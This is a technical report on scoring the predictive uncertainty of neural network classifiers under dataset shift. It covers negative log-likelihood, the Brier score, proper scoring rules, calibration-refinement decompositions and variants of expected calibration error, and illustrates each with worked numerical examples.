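# Metrics for judging predictive uncertainty under dataset shift

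## What a score for predictive uncertainty has to judge

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as tissue samples to tumor or no tumor. Most neural network classifiers also output a probability for every class, and people use these probabilities to decide when to act on a prediction and when to pass the case to a human. The probabilities express the model's predictive uncertainty. Scores for judging their quality include negative log-likelihood, the Brier score, expected calibration error and the accuracy-rejection curve, and these can rank the same models differently. The choice of score matters most when the data in use no longer resemble the training data, because that is when the probabilities tend to be unreliable.

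### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifying network computes one number per class, the logit. Logits can be negative or larger than one, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

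$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose the logits for cat, dog and horse are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This vector is the model's predictive distribution for the input, written f(X). The model predicts the class with the highest probability, here cat, and that probability, 0.67, is its confidence. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three changes nothing. Widening the gaps between them makes the probabilities more extreme.

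Softmax does not guarantee that predictions with a confidence of 0.67 are right 67 percent of the time. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) warn against reading the softmax output as certainty. In their two-class example, the network has learned from inputs in a narrow range, and its fitted function continues in the same direction outside that range. As a result, the softmax output is 1 at a point far from any training example.

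Accuracy cannot reveal poor uncertainty estimates because it counts only how often the top class is correct. Suppose two models each have an accuracy of 80% on 100 cases, but one gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8 and the other gives 0.99. A doctor who reviews every prediction with confidence below 0.9 would check all of the first model's predictions and none of the second's, and so would miss all 20 of the second model's errors.

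The more accurate of two networks may be the more overconfident or the more underconfident one, and their accuracies alone don't show which. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its confidence was far too high. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that several newer image models are underconfident on ordinary test images, so the long-standing lesson that modern networks are overconfident no longer always holds. One of these models, ConvNeXt, gets 86.2 percent of images right on ImageNet, a standard set with 1,000 classes, and its confidence differs from its accuracy by about 9 percentage points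 on average, mostly by being too low. An older Vision Transformer gets 81.8 percent right, and its confidence differs from its accuracy by about 4 points.

### Shifted inputs that still have a right answer

Developers usually test a classifier on data held back from the same source as its training data. Dataset shift occurs when the data a model is used or tested on has a different distribution from its training data. Its causes can be ordinary. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a Google Research post by Snoek and Nado (2020), mentions camera lenses that become blurry, sensors that degrade, and chest X-rays from hospitals not represented in the training set.

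In all these examples, the input looks different but still belongs to one of the known classes. Researchers often call this covariate shift. Every score in this report can be computed on such data, because each one uses only the model's probabilities and a true label from among the model's classes.

The most common test of this kind uses damaged images. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 types of algorithmic corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. Some imitate the grain of a photograph taken in low light or the blur of a moving camera; others add snow, frost, fog or JPEG compression artifacts. They ask researchers not to train on the corrupted images, so that the corruptions remain new to the model. The images need no new labels because the corruptions don't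 change which object is shown, and the five levels let researchers plot any score against severity.

At the highest severity level, the original labels become doubtful. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the internal representations of image models, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), a study of models for satellite and aerial images, defines a shift as covariate only to the extent that the label remains recoverable. When the label is not recoverable, even an ideal model could do no better than report how common each class is, so part of a bad score reflects the image rather than the model.

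Real-world shifts are more complicated than synthetic corruption. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets whose shifts arise in real applications. One contains patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the model has to detect tumors in patches from a hospital absent from its training data. The hospitals stain their slides differently, and earlier work suggests that staining is the main source of variation. Another contains photographs of 182 animal species from automatic cameras, with separate sets of cameras for training and testing. A new camera brings a new background, angle and light, and also a different mix of animals, so the class frequencies change along with the appearance of the images. Class frequencies also change in four of the eight tasks that Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) put together from natural and medical images in *Where are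 we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. Corrupting images at five levels of severity leaves these frequencies fixed. Koh and colleagues also caution that robustness to synthetic corruption may not carry over to real shifts, which limits the conclusions that can be drawn from a ranking on corrupted images alone.

### Inputs of unknown classes

Snoek and Nado give a more extreme example, a picture of an airplane shown to a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs. Neither class is correct, so there is no true-class probability for computing negative log-likelihood and no outcome to compare the probabilities with for the Brier score. Calibration error requires some predictions to be right, and here none can be. The model also cannot assign probability to "neither", because the softmax probabilities of the two classes always add up to one. Its confidence therefore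 cannot fall below 0.5.

Whether the usual scores apply to an input depends on whether it belongs to one of the classifier's classes, and has little to do with how strange it looks. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier for apes and bears. An ape of a breed missing from the training data is a shifted input with a right answer. Neither a meerkat nor a house number has one, although the meerkat looks much more like the images in that dataset.

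Researchers therefore use other measures for unknown classes. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), the benchmark study behind Snoek and Nado's post, reports only how confident the models are on such inputs and how evenly they spread the probability (the entropy of the predictive distribution). Jaeger and colleagues propose a convention that makes ranking scores usable again. They count every input of an unknown class as a failure and check whether the model's confidence on it ranks below its confidence on correct predictions for known classes. They exclude ordinary mistakes on known classes from this test so that the result reflects the unknown inputs. The convention still gives no way to measure how wrong a probability of 0.6 for "cat" is when the picture shows an airplane, if airplanes are an unknown class.

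### The methods that the scores rank

The baseline in most comparisons is a single network with unmodified softmax output. The other methods try to improve those probabilities by adjusting them afterwards or by averaging over several networks.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single number, the temperature T, before the softmax. With the logits 2, 1 and 0 from above, T = 2 lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51, and T = 0.5 raises it to 0.87. A very high temperature pushes all classes toward equal probability, and a temperature near zero gives almost all the probability to the top class. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property. To choose T, a developer sets aside labeled data and picks the value with the lowest negative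 log-likelihood on them. The search is easy, but the result depends on the data set aside. If the model makes no mistakes on them, the best temperature is zero, which gives every prediction total confidence. Guo and colleagues also assume that these data and the later test data come from the same distribution. Under shift that assumption fails, but T keeps the value chosen on the earlier data.

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. In Monte Carlo dropout, Gal and Ghahramani also use it at test time. They pass the same input through the network many times, with different units off each time, and average the outputs.

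Variational inference replaces each weight in the network, normally a single number, with a probability distribution over values. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, learn a mean and a spread for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters. Training balances fitting the data against staying close to a distribution fixed in advance. To make a prediction, the method draws several complete sets of weights and averages the resulting networks' outputs. This approximates the exact Bayesian calculation, which is infeasible for networks of practical size.

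A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks, each trained independently on all the training data from a different random start. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five networks. It also reports that results were worse when each network was trained on its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples. Averaging lowers confidence when the networks disagree. If one network puts 0.98 on cat and another puts 0.98 on dog, the average is about half for each.

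Averaging the predictions of an ensemble can also change which class gets the highest probability. An ensemble may therefore score better than a single network because it classifies more cases correctly, because its probabilities are better, or both, whereas temperature scaling can improve only the probabilities. A score that mixes accuracy with the quality of the probabilities does not separate these reasons.

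### Four questions

The scores fall into four families, and each corresponds to a different question about the same predictions.

- Negative log-likelihood: how probable did the model make what actually happened?
- Brier score: how far were its probabilities from the outcome?
- Calibration error: do the stated probabilities match the frequencies, so that cases with a confidence of 0.8 turn out right 80 percent of the time?
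- Rejection curves: are the errors among the least confident cases, so that setting those aside leaves mostly correct predictions?

A model can do well on one measure and badly on another because its predictions have several properties that vary separately. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish how often the classifier is right, whether its confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones, and whether its confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration error measures only the last of these. A rejection curve depends on accuracy and ranking, so halving every confidence would not change it. Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score depend on all three properties, but weight them differently.

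Two extreme models show that calibration and the ability to rank errors by confidence are separate properties. The first assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two equally common classes, whatever the input. It is right half the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence never varies and can't help find the errors. Lehmann and colleagues make the general point that a model which only ever reports the class frequencies is calibrated but uninformative. The second model gets 80 of 100 cases right, with a confidence of 0.99 on those and 0.95 on the 20 errors. Its ranking is perfect, because setting aside the 20 least confident cases removes every error. But it is poorly calibrated, with an average confidence of about 98 percent and an accuracy of 80 percent.

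Even negative log-likelihood and the Brier score can rank models differently. Suppose two models make nearly the same prediction, except that one gives the true class a probability of one in a thousand and the other gives it one in a million. Their Brier scores are almost equal, but the second model's negative log-likelihood is twice as large. A few predictions like the second can make a model's average negative log-likelihood much worse while barely changing its Brier score.

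Such cases also occur in practice. Guo and colleagues tracked a 110-layer network as it trained on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its test error fell from 29 to 27 percent while its negative log-likelihood got worse, so it was choosing the right class more often but assigning worse probabilities. Shift can also make the scores disagree. When Hekler and colleagues tested their newer models on increasingly corrupted images, both accuracy and calibration error fell. Corruption tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, and these models were underconfident before corruption. Judged by calibration error alone, they would have seemed to do better on corrupted images.

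The data used to compute a score can matter as much as the question the score is meant to answer. Lehmann and colleagues compared networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images with networks pretrained on everyday photographs, training only a small final layer for each task. On two datasets where all the networks received the same color images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on clean images was 2.3 percentage points for the first group and 2.4 for the second. Under simulated cloud at the third severity level, the gap was 44 points for the first group and 25 for the second, a difference that the clean test set could not have revealed.

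## Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score both compare a model's predictive distribution with the class that turned out to be true, and average the result over the test cases. Lower is better for both. Write f_k for the probability that the model gives to class k, and let y_k be 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The loss on a single case is then

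$$\text{NLL} = -\log f_{\text{true}} \qquad\qquad \text{Brier} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (f_k - y_k)^2$$

Suppose a model looks at a picture and gives probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for horse. If the picture shows a cat, the NLL is 0.36 (with natural logarithms) and the Brier score is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. If it shows a dog, the NLL is 1.61 and the Brier score is 1.14.

NLL depends only on the probability the model assigns to the true class, while the Brier score also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes. If the true class gets 0.7, the Brier score is 0.18 when one wrong class gets the remaining 0.3, and 0.135 when two wrong classes share it equally.

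Authors scale the Brier score differently. Some sum over the classes, as above, while Ovadia and colleagues divide that sum by the number of classes. In binary problems, many authors square the error on only one class, which gives the same result as dividing the sum by two. The scaling can't change a ranking on one dataset, but it makes published values hard to compare. A summed score of 0.2 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, becomes 0.0002 after division. The values below are sums unless stated otherwise.

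### Proper scoring rules

For some plausible losses, reporting the true probabilities does not give the lowest average loss. Suppose a forecaster knows that the probability of rain is 0.7, and the loss is one minus the probability given to what happens. Reporting 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.42 (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), but reporting that rain is certain gives 0.30, so the forecaster can lower the average loss by exaggerating. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, find the same fault in the continuous version of this linear score, despite its intuitive appeal.

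A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probabilities minimizes expected loss, and strictly proper if no other report does. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because reports of 0.7 and 0.99 for the same class receive the same score.

NLL and the Brier score are both strictly proper. For a binary outcome the proof takes a few lines. Let q be the true probability of the event and p the reported one. The expected NLL and its derivative are

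$$L(p) = -q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p), \qquad L'(p) = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

The derivative is negative for p below q and positive for p above q, so the expected loss falls until p reaches q and rises afterwards. The expected Brier score is

$$2q(1-p)^2 + 2(1-q)p^2 = 2(p-q)^2 + 2q(1-q)$$

Only the term 2(p − q)² depends on the reported probability, and it is zero only when p = q. In the rain example, raising the reported probability from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the expected NLL from 0.61 to 0.76 and the expected Brier score from 0.42 to 0.50.

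Under a proper scoring rule, the true probabilities score better on average than any alternative. But real models almost always predict incorrect probabilities, and properness doesn't determine which of two incorrect predictions is better.

### Calibration and refinement

The expected Brier score above has one term for the error in the reported probability and another that remains even when that probability is right. Every proper score can be split this way, which separates calibration from refinement.

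Group together all the cases that receive the same output f(X). Each class occurs with some frequency in the group. Call the vector of these frequencies C, or formally C = E[Y | f(X)], where Y is the one-hot label. The model is calibrated if f(X) = C in every group. Now write ℓ(p, q) for the expected loss of reporting p when the true frequencies are q. The average loss in the group is ℓ(f(X), C), and adding and subtracting ℓ(C, C) gives

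$$\ell(f(X), C) = \big[\ell(f(X), C) - \ell(C, C)\big] + \ell(C, C)$$

The bracket is the extra loss from reporting f(X) instead of the group's true frequencies. It is called the divergence, d(f(X), C), and properness guarantees that it is never negative. The last term is the entropy, e(C). Averaging over all groups gives

$$E[\text{loss}] = E[d(f(X), C)] + E[e(C)]$$

The average divergence is the calibration part of the loss, and the average entropy is the refinement part. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derived this split for any strictly proper score and any finite number of classes. DeGroot and Fienberg published a similar result for two classes in 1982.

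| Score | Divergence d(f, C) | Entropy e(C) |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ C_k log(C_k / f_k) | Shannon entropy, −Σ C_k log C_k |
| Brier score | squared distance, Σ (f_k − C_k)² | Gini index, Σ C_k (1 − C_k) |

The KL divergence depends on the ratios between actual and reported probabilities, and the squared distance depends on their differences. Most people use "calibration error" to mean the absolute gap between these probabilities, which is different from both divergences. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that no fixed proper loss has the absolute gap as its divergence, so the usual expected calibration error is not a component of either score.

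Replacing every output with its C would remove the calibration part and leave the refinement part unchanged. The refinement part is low when the outputs sort the cases into groups in which nearly all cases have the same outcome. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) splits the refinement part further, into information that the model lost and uncertainty that remains when the input is known. In the paper's example, an event has a probability of 0.9 for half of the inputs and 0.1 for the other half, and the model always reports 0.5. The calibration part is zero. The Brier score is 0.50, of which 0.32 comes from treating the two kinds of input alike and 0.18 would remain for a perfect model.

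Each part of this second split requires a different remedy. Recalibration reduces only the calibration part. Recovering lost information requires a different model, and reducing the remainder requires richer inputs or better data. Heavy image corruption increases the remainder.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Meteorologists use an older, three-part form of the Brier score, which Allan Murphy introduced in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). For yes-or-no events, with the squared error counted on one class only, it is

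$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}(p_j - o_j)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}(o_j - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here N is the number of forecasts, n_j is the number of times the forecaster issued the probability p_j, o_j is the fraction of those times the event happened, and ō is the fraction of all forecasts for which it happened. The reliability term is the same calibration part as before. Despite its name, it measures error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the o_j are from ō, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty minus resolution equals refinement.

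Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.9 on 50 days and 0.1 on another 50, and it rains on 40 of the first 50 days and 10 of the second 50. Reliability is 0.1² = 0.01, because each forecast differs from the observed frequency of rain by 0.1. Resolution is 0.09, uncertainty is 0.25, and the Brier score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gets the same terms by scoring the original forecasts, the recalibrated forecasts and a constant forecast of the overall frequency. Reliability is the original score minus the recalibrated score (0.17 − 0.16), and resolution is the constant forecast's score minus the recalibrated score (0.25 − 0.16). The method also works for NLL or any other score. Siegert notes that when forecasts take continuous values and the analyst sorts them into bins, Murphy's three terms no longer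 add up exactly to the score.

The Brier score's uncertainty term depends only on the data, so comparing scores across test sets can be misleading. The uninformative strategy of always reporting the event's overall frequency scores 0.25 when the event happens half the time, but 0.0099 when it happens once in a hundred cases. A shift that changes the mix of classes can therefore lower a model's Brier score even if the model has not improved. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of cases.

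### How one total can hide opposite changes

Because the total is a sum, one part can rise while the other falls, which can happen when models are averaged. For example, suppose two models predict a disease that half the patients have. Each uses a different medical test, is right 80 percent of the time and always has a confidence of 0.8, so both are perfectly calibrated. In this example, the two tests err independently of each other among the sick and among the healthy.

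The models agree on 68 percent of patients. On these the averaged confidence is still 0.8, but the shared prediction is right 94 percent of the time. Where they disagree, the average is 0.5. Averaging improves the Brier score from 0.320 to 0.262 because refinement falls from 0.320 to 0.235, which outweighs the rise in the calibration part from zero to 0.027. The average is too cautious because two independent tests are stronger evidence than one. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) explain in *Every pooling rule has its world* that one should multiply the odds in such a case. Multiplying 4 to 1 by 4 to 1 gives 16 to 1, or 94 percent. The networks in a deep ensemble share their training data and their input, so their evidence overlaps far more than in this example. Still, a better total Brier score for an ensemble doesn't show that its calibration has improved.

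The two parts can also move in different directions while a single network trains. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) estimated both parts of the NLL for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Calibration error and refinement error were lowest at different times, so the training step with the lowest total was best for neither. They recommend choosing the step with the best refinement and correcting calibration afterwards, which gave a lower test loss across several architectures and types of data. This may explain why Guo and colleagues saw one network's test error fall late in training while its NLL got worse, since its refinement may still have been improving as its calibration deteriorated.

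Judging a model by calibration alone is no safer. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) took a popular vision transformer and replaced its confidence on every ImageNet picture with a single value, the model's accuracy on 10,000 held-out images. They divided the remaining probability equally among the other 999 classes. On the 40,000 test images, accuracy stayed at 85.1 percent and the estimated calibration error fell from 9.4 percentage points to 0.2, lower than with any standard recalibration method they tried. But a constant confidence can't help identify which predictions are wrong, and both proper scores got worse, with NLL rising from 0.65 to 1.45 and the Brier score from 0.23 to 0.28.

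NLL more than doubled here, while the Brier score rose by about a fifth. After the change, the model gives the true class a probability of about 0.00015 whenever it is wrong. Each such error adds 8.8 to the NLL before averaging, but only about 1.7 to the Brier score.

### Two models that the scores rank differently

The Brier score of a single case is at most 2, which it reaches when a model gives a wrong class a probability of 1. NLL has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the true class gets a probability of zero. Chidambaram and Ge got an infinite NLL on the test images with two standard recalibration methods, histogram binning and isotonic regression, which can set a class's probability to exactly zero. The Brier scores of these methods were 0.27 and 0.24, respectively.

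A few confident errors can thus decide an NLL comparison. For example, suppose two binary classifiers are tested on the same 100 cases. Model A gives the true class a probability of 0.9999 in 98 cases and 0.0001 in the other two. Model B gives it 0.9 in the same 98 cases and 0.1 in the same two. Both make the same two errors, so both are 98 percent accurate. Model A has the better Brier score, 0.040 against 0.052, but model B has the better NLL, 0.149 against 0.184.

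The split into calibration and refinement shows where the disagreement comes from. If each model predicts each class 50 times and is wrong in one of those 50 predictions, then C is 0.98 for the predicted class and 0.02 for the other, whichever model made the prediction.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score: calibration part | 0.001 | 0.013 |
| Brier score: refinement part | 0.039 | 0.039 |
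| Brier score: total | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| NLL: calibration part | 0.086 | 0.051 |
| NLL: refinement part | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| NLL: total | 0.184 | 0.149 |

The refinement parts are equal because the models sort the cases in the same way, so the disagreement is only about which model is worse calibrated. Model A's confidence is 2 percentage points too high and model B's is 8 points too low, so A is closer in squared distance. But A is much further off in the ratio of implied to actual error rate. Its confidence implies one error in 10,000 predictions when the actual rate is one in 50, an underestimate by a factor of 200, whereas B overestimates the error rate by a factor of five.

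Bröcker describes when proper scores must agree on how to rank two models. If both models are calibrated and one model's outputs contain all the information in the other's, the more informative model does at least as well on every proper score. Without calibration, the more informative model can score worse because its poor reliability can outweigh the other model's poor resolution. If neither model's outputs contain all the information in the other's, Bröcker expects the ranking to depend on the score. Models are rarely calibrated under dataset shift, so proper scores may rank them differently.

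This example shows a drawback of each score. Ovadia and colleagues warn that NLL can put too much emphasis on tail probabilities (those close to zero). Two cases account for more than 99.9 percent of model A's NLL. If A and B had both been right about one of these cases, A would have had the lower NLL, 0.092 against 0.127. A single wrong label in the test set could therefore reverse the models' ranking.

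The drawback they give for the Brier score is that it is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. Suppose an event happens once in 1,000 cases, and a model underestimates its probability by a factor of 100, putting it at one in 100,000. Compared with reporting the true probability, this raises the expected Brier score by only about 0.1 percent but the expected NLL by 46 percent.

### Choosing a score by the decision it serves

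Whether these are really drawbacks depends on what people do with the probabilities. Suppose a clinic orders a follow-up test whenever the predicted probability of a disease is at least c. The threshold reflects the costs of the two possible mistakes: testing a healthy patient costs c, and missing a sick one costs 1 − c. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, call the average cost of acting on a model's probabilities at a given threshold its regret, R(c). They use an older result that expresses both scores as regret added up over all thresholds:

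$$\text{Brier} \propto \int_0^1 R(c)\, dc \qquad\qquad \text{NLL} = \int_0^1 \frac{R(c)}{c(1-c)}\, dc$$

The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while NLL gives more weight to extreme ones, about 25 times as much at 1 percent as at 50 percent. Gneiting and Raftery also report these weights.

Suppose half of the 100 patients are sick. The two models above lead to the same decisions at any threshold between 10 and 90 percent. Below 10 percent (and above A's lowest probability, 0.01 percent), a clinic using model B tests everyone, at a cost of 50c for the 50 healthy patients. A clinic using model A tests only 50 patients, including one who is healthy, and misses one sick patient, for a total cost of c + (1 − c) = 1. Model A therefore has the lower cost at thresholds from 2 to 10 percent. Model B has the lower cost below 2 percent, so a clinic that tests anyone with at least a 1 percent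 risk would be right to choose it. The results are symmetric at high thresholds. Model B has the better NLL because NLL gives extra weight to extreme thresholds.

Both scores average over all thresholds, but most clinics use only a narrow range. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) makes this objection to the Brier score, which gives a threshold of 90 percent the same weight as one of 5 percent, even for someone who uses only one of the two. Assel and colleagues objected in 2017 that much of the full range consists of thresholds no clinician would consider, and they preferred net benefit, which is computed at one threshold at a time.

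Flores and colleagues accept the point but reject the conclusion. They show that net benefit is itself a rescaled form of regret, and they propose versions of both scores that average only over a plausible range, such as 5 to 20 percent. In the example, model A is never worse than model B within that range and is better in part of it, so it scores better with either weighting.

The argument assumes that the share of sick patients is the same in training and use. Dataset shift may change that share, and then the regret measured on old data can be a poor guide to losses in the new setting.

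Someone who can't name a range of thresholds can still look at each one separately. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes the Brier curve, which plots the loss against the relative seriousness of false positives and false negatives. The area under the curve is the Brier score. A second, lower curve shows what the loss would be with perfect calibration, so the gap between the two shows which users the miscalibration hurts most.

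The decision also matters when people use the probabilities to sort cases by uncertainty. Every proper score has an entropy that can measure the uncertainty of a single prediction, and different entropies can rank the same two cases differently. Shannon entropy and the Gini index are both higher for a prediction of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 than for one of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. But if both predictions are calibrated, the first is wrong 40 percent of the time and the second half the time, so someone who wants to avoid wrong predictions should set the second aside.

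*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) shows that when a model can abstain on the cases it is least sure of, the uncertainty measure should be derived from the same loss used to score the remaining predictions. If that loss is the error rate, the measure is one minus the highest predicted probability. In the paper's experiments on other tasks, mutual information, which is derived from NLL and measures disagreement among an ensemble's networks, worked best for detecting inputs unlike the training data. A measure derived from the error rate worked best for choosing which new examples to label for training.

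## What calibration error measures and what it leaves out

Calibration error expresses the mismatch between a model's probabilities and the frequencies of the outcomes as an average gap, which is easier to read than the calibration part of NLL or the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, let f(X) again be the predicted probability and C the frequency of the event among the cases that receive it. The true calibration error has two common versions, which differ in the norm, the rule for combining the gaps into one number:

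$$\text{CE}_{L1} = E\,|f(X) - C| \qquad\qquad \text{CE}_{L2} = \sqrt{E\,(f(X) - C)^2}$$

The L2 version gives large gaps more weight and is never smaller than the L1 version. If one forecaster is off by 10 percentage points every day, and another is off by 20 points on half the days and not off at all on the rest, both have an L1 error of 0.10, but their L2 errors are 0.10 and 0.14. The square of the L2 error is the calibration part of the Brier score.

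The averages cover the whole population on which the model is used, so dataset shift can change the true calibration error even if the model stays the same. Nobody observes C directly, so researchers have to estimate the error from a sample. The name "expected calibration error" is ambiguous. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) uses it for the population quantity, but most papers use it for the estimate. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) prefers "estimated calibration error" for that reason. Below, ECE means the estimate.

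### Confidence, single classes and whole vectors

With more than two classes, "calibrated" can mean at least three things, which Silva Filho and colleagues separate:

- Confidence calibration: of the predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 percent are right.
- Classwise calibration: of the cases to which the model gives a particular class a probability of 0.3, 30 percent belong to that class, and likewise for every class and probability.
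- Full-vector calibration: among the cases that receive the same vector of probabilities, the classes occur with those frequencies.

Ordinary ECE measures only the calibration of the confidence, while the split of proper scores into calibration and refinement uses the full vector of predicted probabilities. Some authors call full-vector calibration "strong", as *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) does. In medical statistics, however, "strong" describes a model whose probabilities are right for every combination of patient characteristics, which *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) considers practically unachievable.

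*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) uses a classifier that sorts images into "no creature", "person" and "animal" to show why calibration should be checked for more than the predicted class. Suppose it gives these classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 on 100 images, of which 60 are empty, 30 show a person and 10 show an animal. The predicted class, "no creature", is correct 60% of the time, which matches its confidence of 0.6, so the ECE is zero. But people appear three times as often as predicted, which matters a great deal if the classifier helps to steer a car. The classwise error, which averages the gaps between predicted and actual frequencies over the three classes, is 0.13, and the full-vector L1 error, which adds them up, is 0.40.

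Classwise calibration does not guarantee calibrated confidence either, although exceptions are rare. Silva Filho and colleagues construct one from 40 cases:

| Cases | Predicted probabilities | Actual cases per class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 2, 4 |
| 10 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 5, 5, 0 |
| 10 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 3, 4, 3 |
| 10 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2, 7, 1 |

Class 1 gets a probability of 0.4 in 20 cases, and 8 of them, or 40 percent, belong to it. The observed frequency also matches the predicted probability for every other class and probability in the table. But only 7 of the 20 predictions made with a confidence of 0.4 are right, or 35 percent, and the full vector of predicted probabilities is wrong in every row.

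The choice between these definitions can reverse a ranking. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues recalibrated an ImageNet classifier with histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin on held-out data. They did this once with all classes pooled and once for each class separately. Pooled binning had the lower ECE, which also pools the classes, at 1.5 percentage points against 8.3. When they computed the error for each class separately and averaged the results, binning by class had the lower error, at 15.6 points against 18.1.

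Researchers keep using the confidence version mostly because it needs only one dimension. With many classes, binning whole vectors would take an enormous number of bins, and most would be empty. Chidambaram and Ge partly justify this choice by showing that, under squared distance, the calibration error of the confidence is never larger than that of the full vector. A high confidence error therefore shows that the vector is miscalibrated, but the vector can be miscalibrated even when the confidence error is low.

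### ECE on 100 predictions

To compute ECE, one sorts the predictions into M bins by confidence, usually of equal width, and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. With n_m of the N predictions in bin m,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions that fall into three of ten bins:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence | Share of predictions × gap |
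|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.90 | −0.05 | −0.025 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 18 | 0.60 | −0.15 | −0.045 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | +0.05 | +0.010 |

ECE sums the absolute values in the last column: 0.025 + 0.045 + 0.010 = 0.08. The model's confidence is off by 8 percentage points on average. The L2 version is 0.092 because squaring gives more weight to the 15-point gap in the middle row. Some papers also report the largest gap in any bin, here 0.15, as the maximum calibration error. That number can depend on a handful of cases if a bin is nearly empty. ECE also depends on the choice of bins and tends to be too high in small samples.

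### What the sign adds

ECE ignores the sign of each bin's error, so the same value could come from an overconfident or an underconfident model. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) therefore also reports a signed calibration error, which drops the absolute value. It is negative when overconfidence predominates and positive when underconfidence does. In the example it is −0.025 − 0.045 + 0.010 = −0.06. The choice of bins doesn't affect the signed error, which always equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, here 0.75 − 0.81. Some papers, such as *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021), subtract in the opposite order, so readers need the definition to interpret a published sign.

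The sign matters because overconfidence keeps errors from reaching the people who should review them, while underconfidence sends those people too many correct predictions. The remedy for overconfidence is a higher temperature, and for underconfidence a lower one. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), a test of a decision model called Laya, average confidence was 0.553 and accuracy was 0.767, so the model was underconfident. The model's documentation reported nearly the same ECE, about 0.21, but presented it as a problem of overconfidence. Raising the temperature on that basis would have made the calibration worse.

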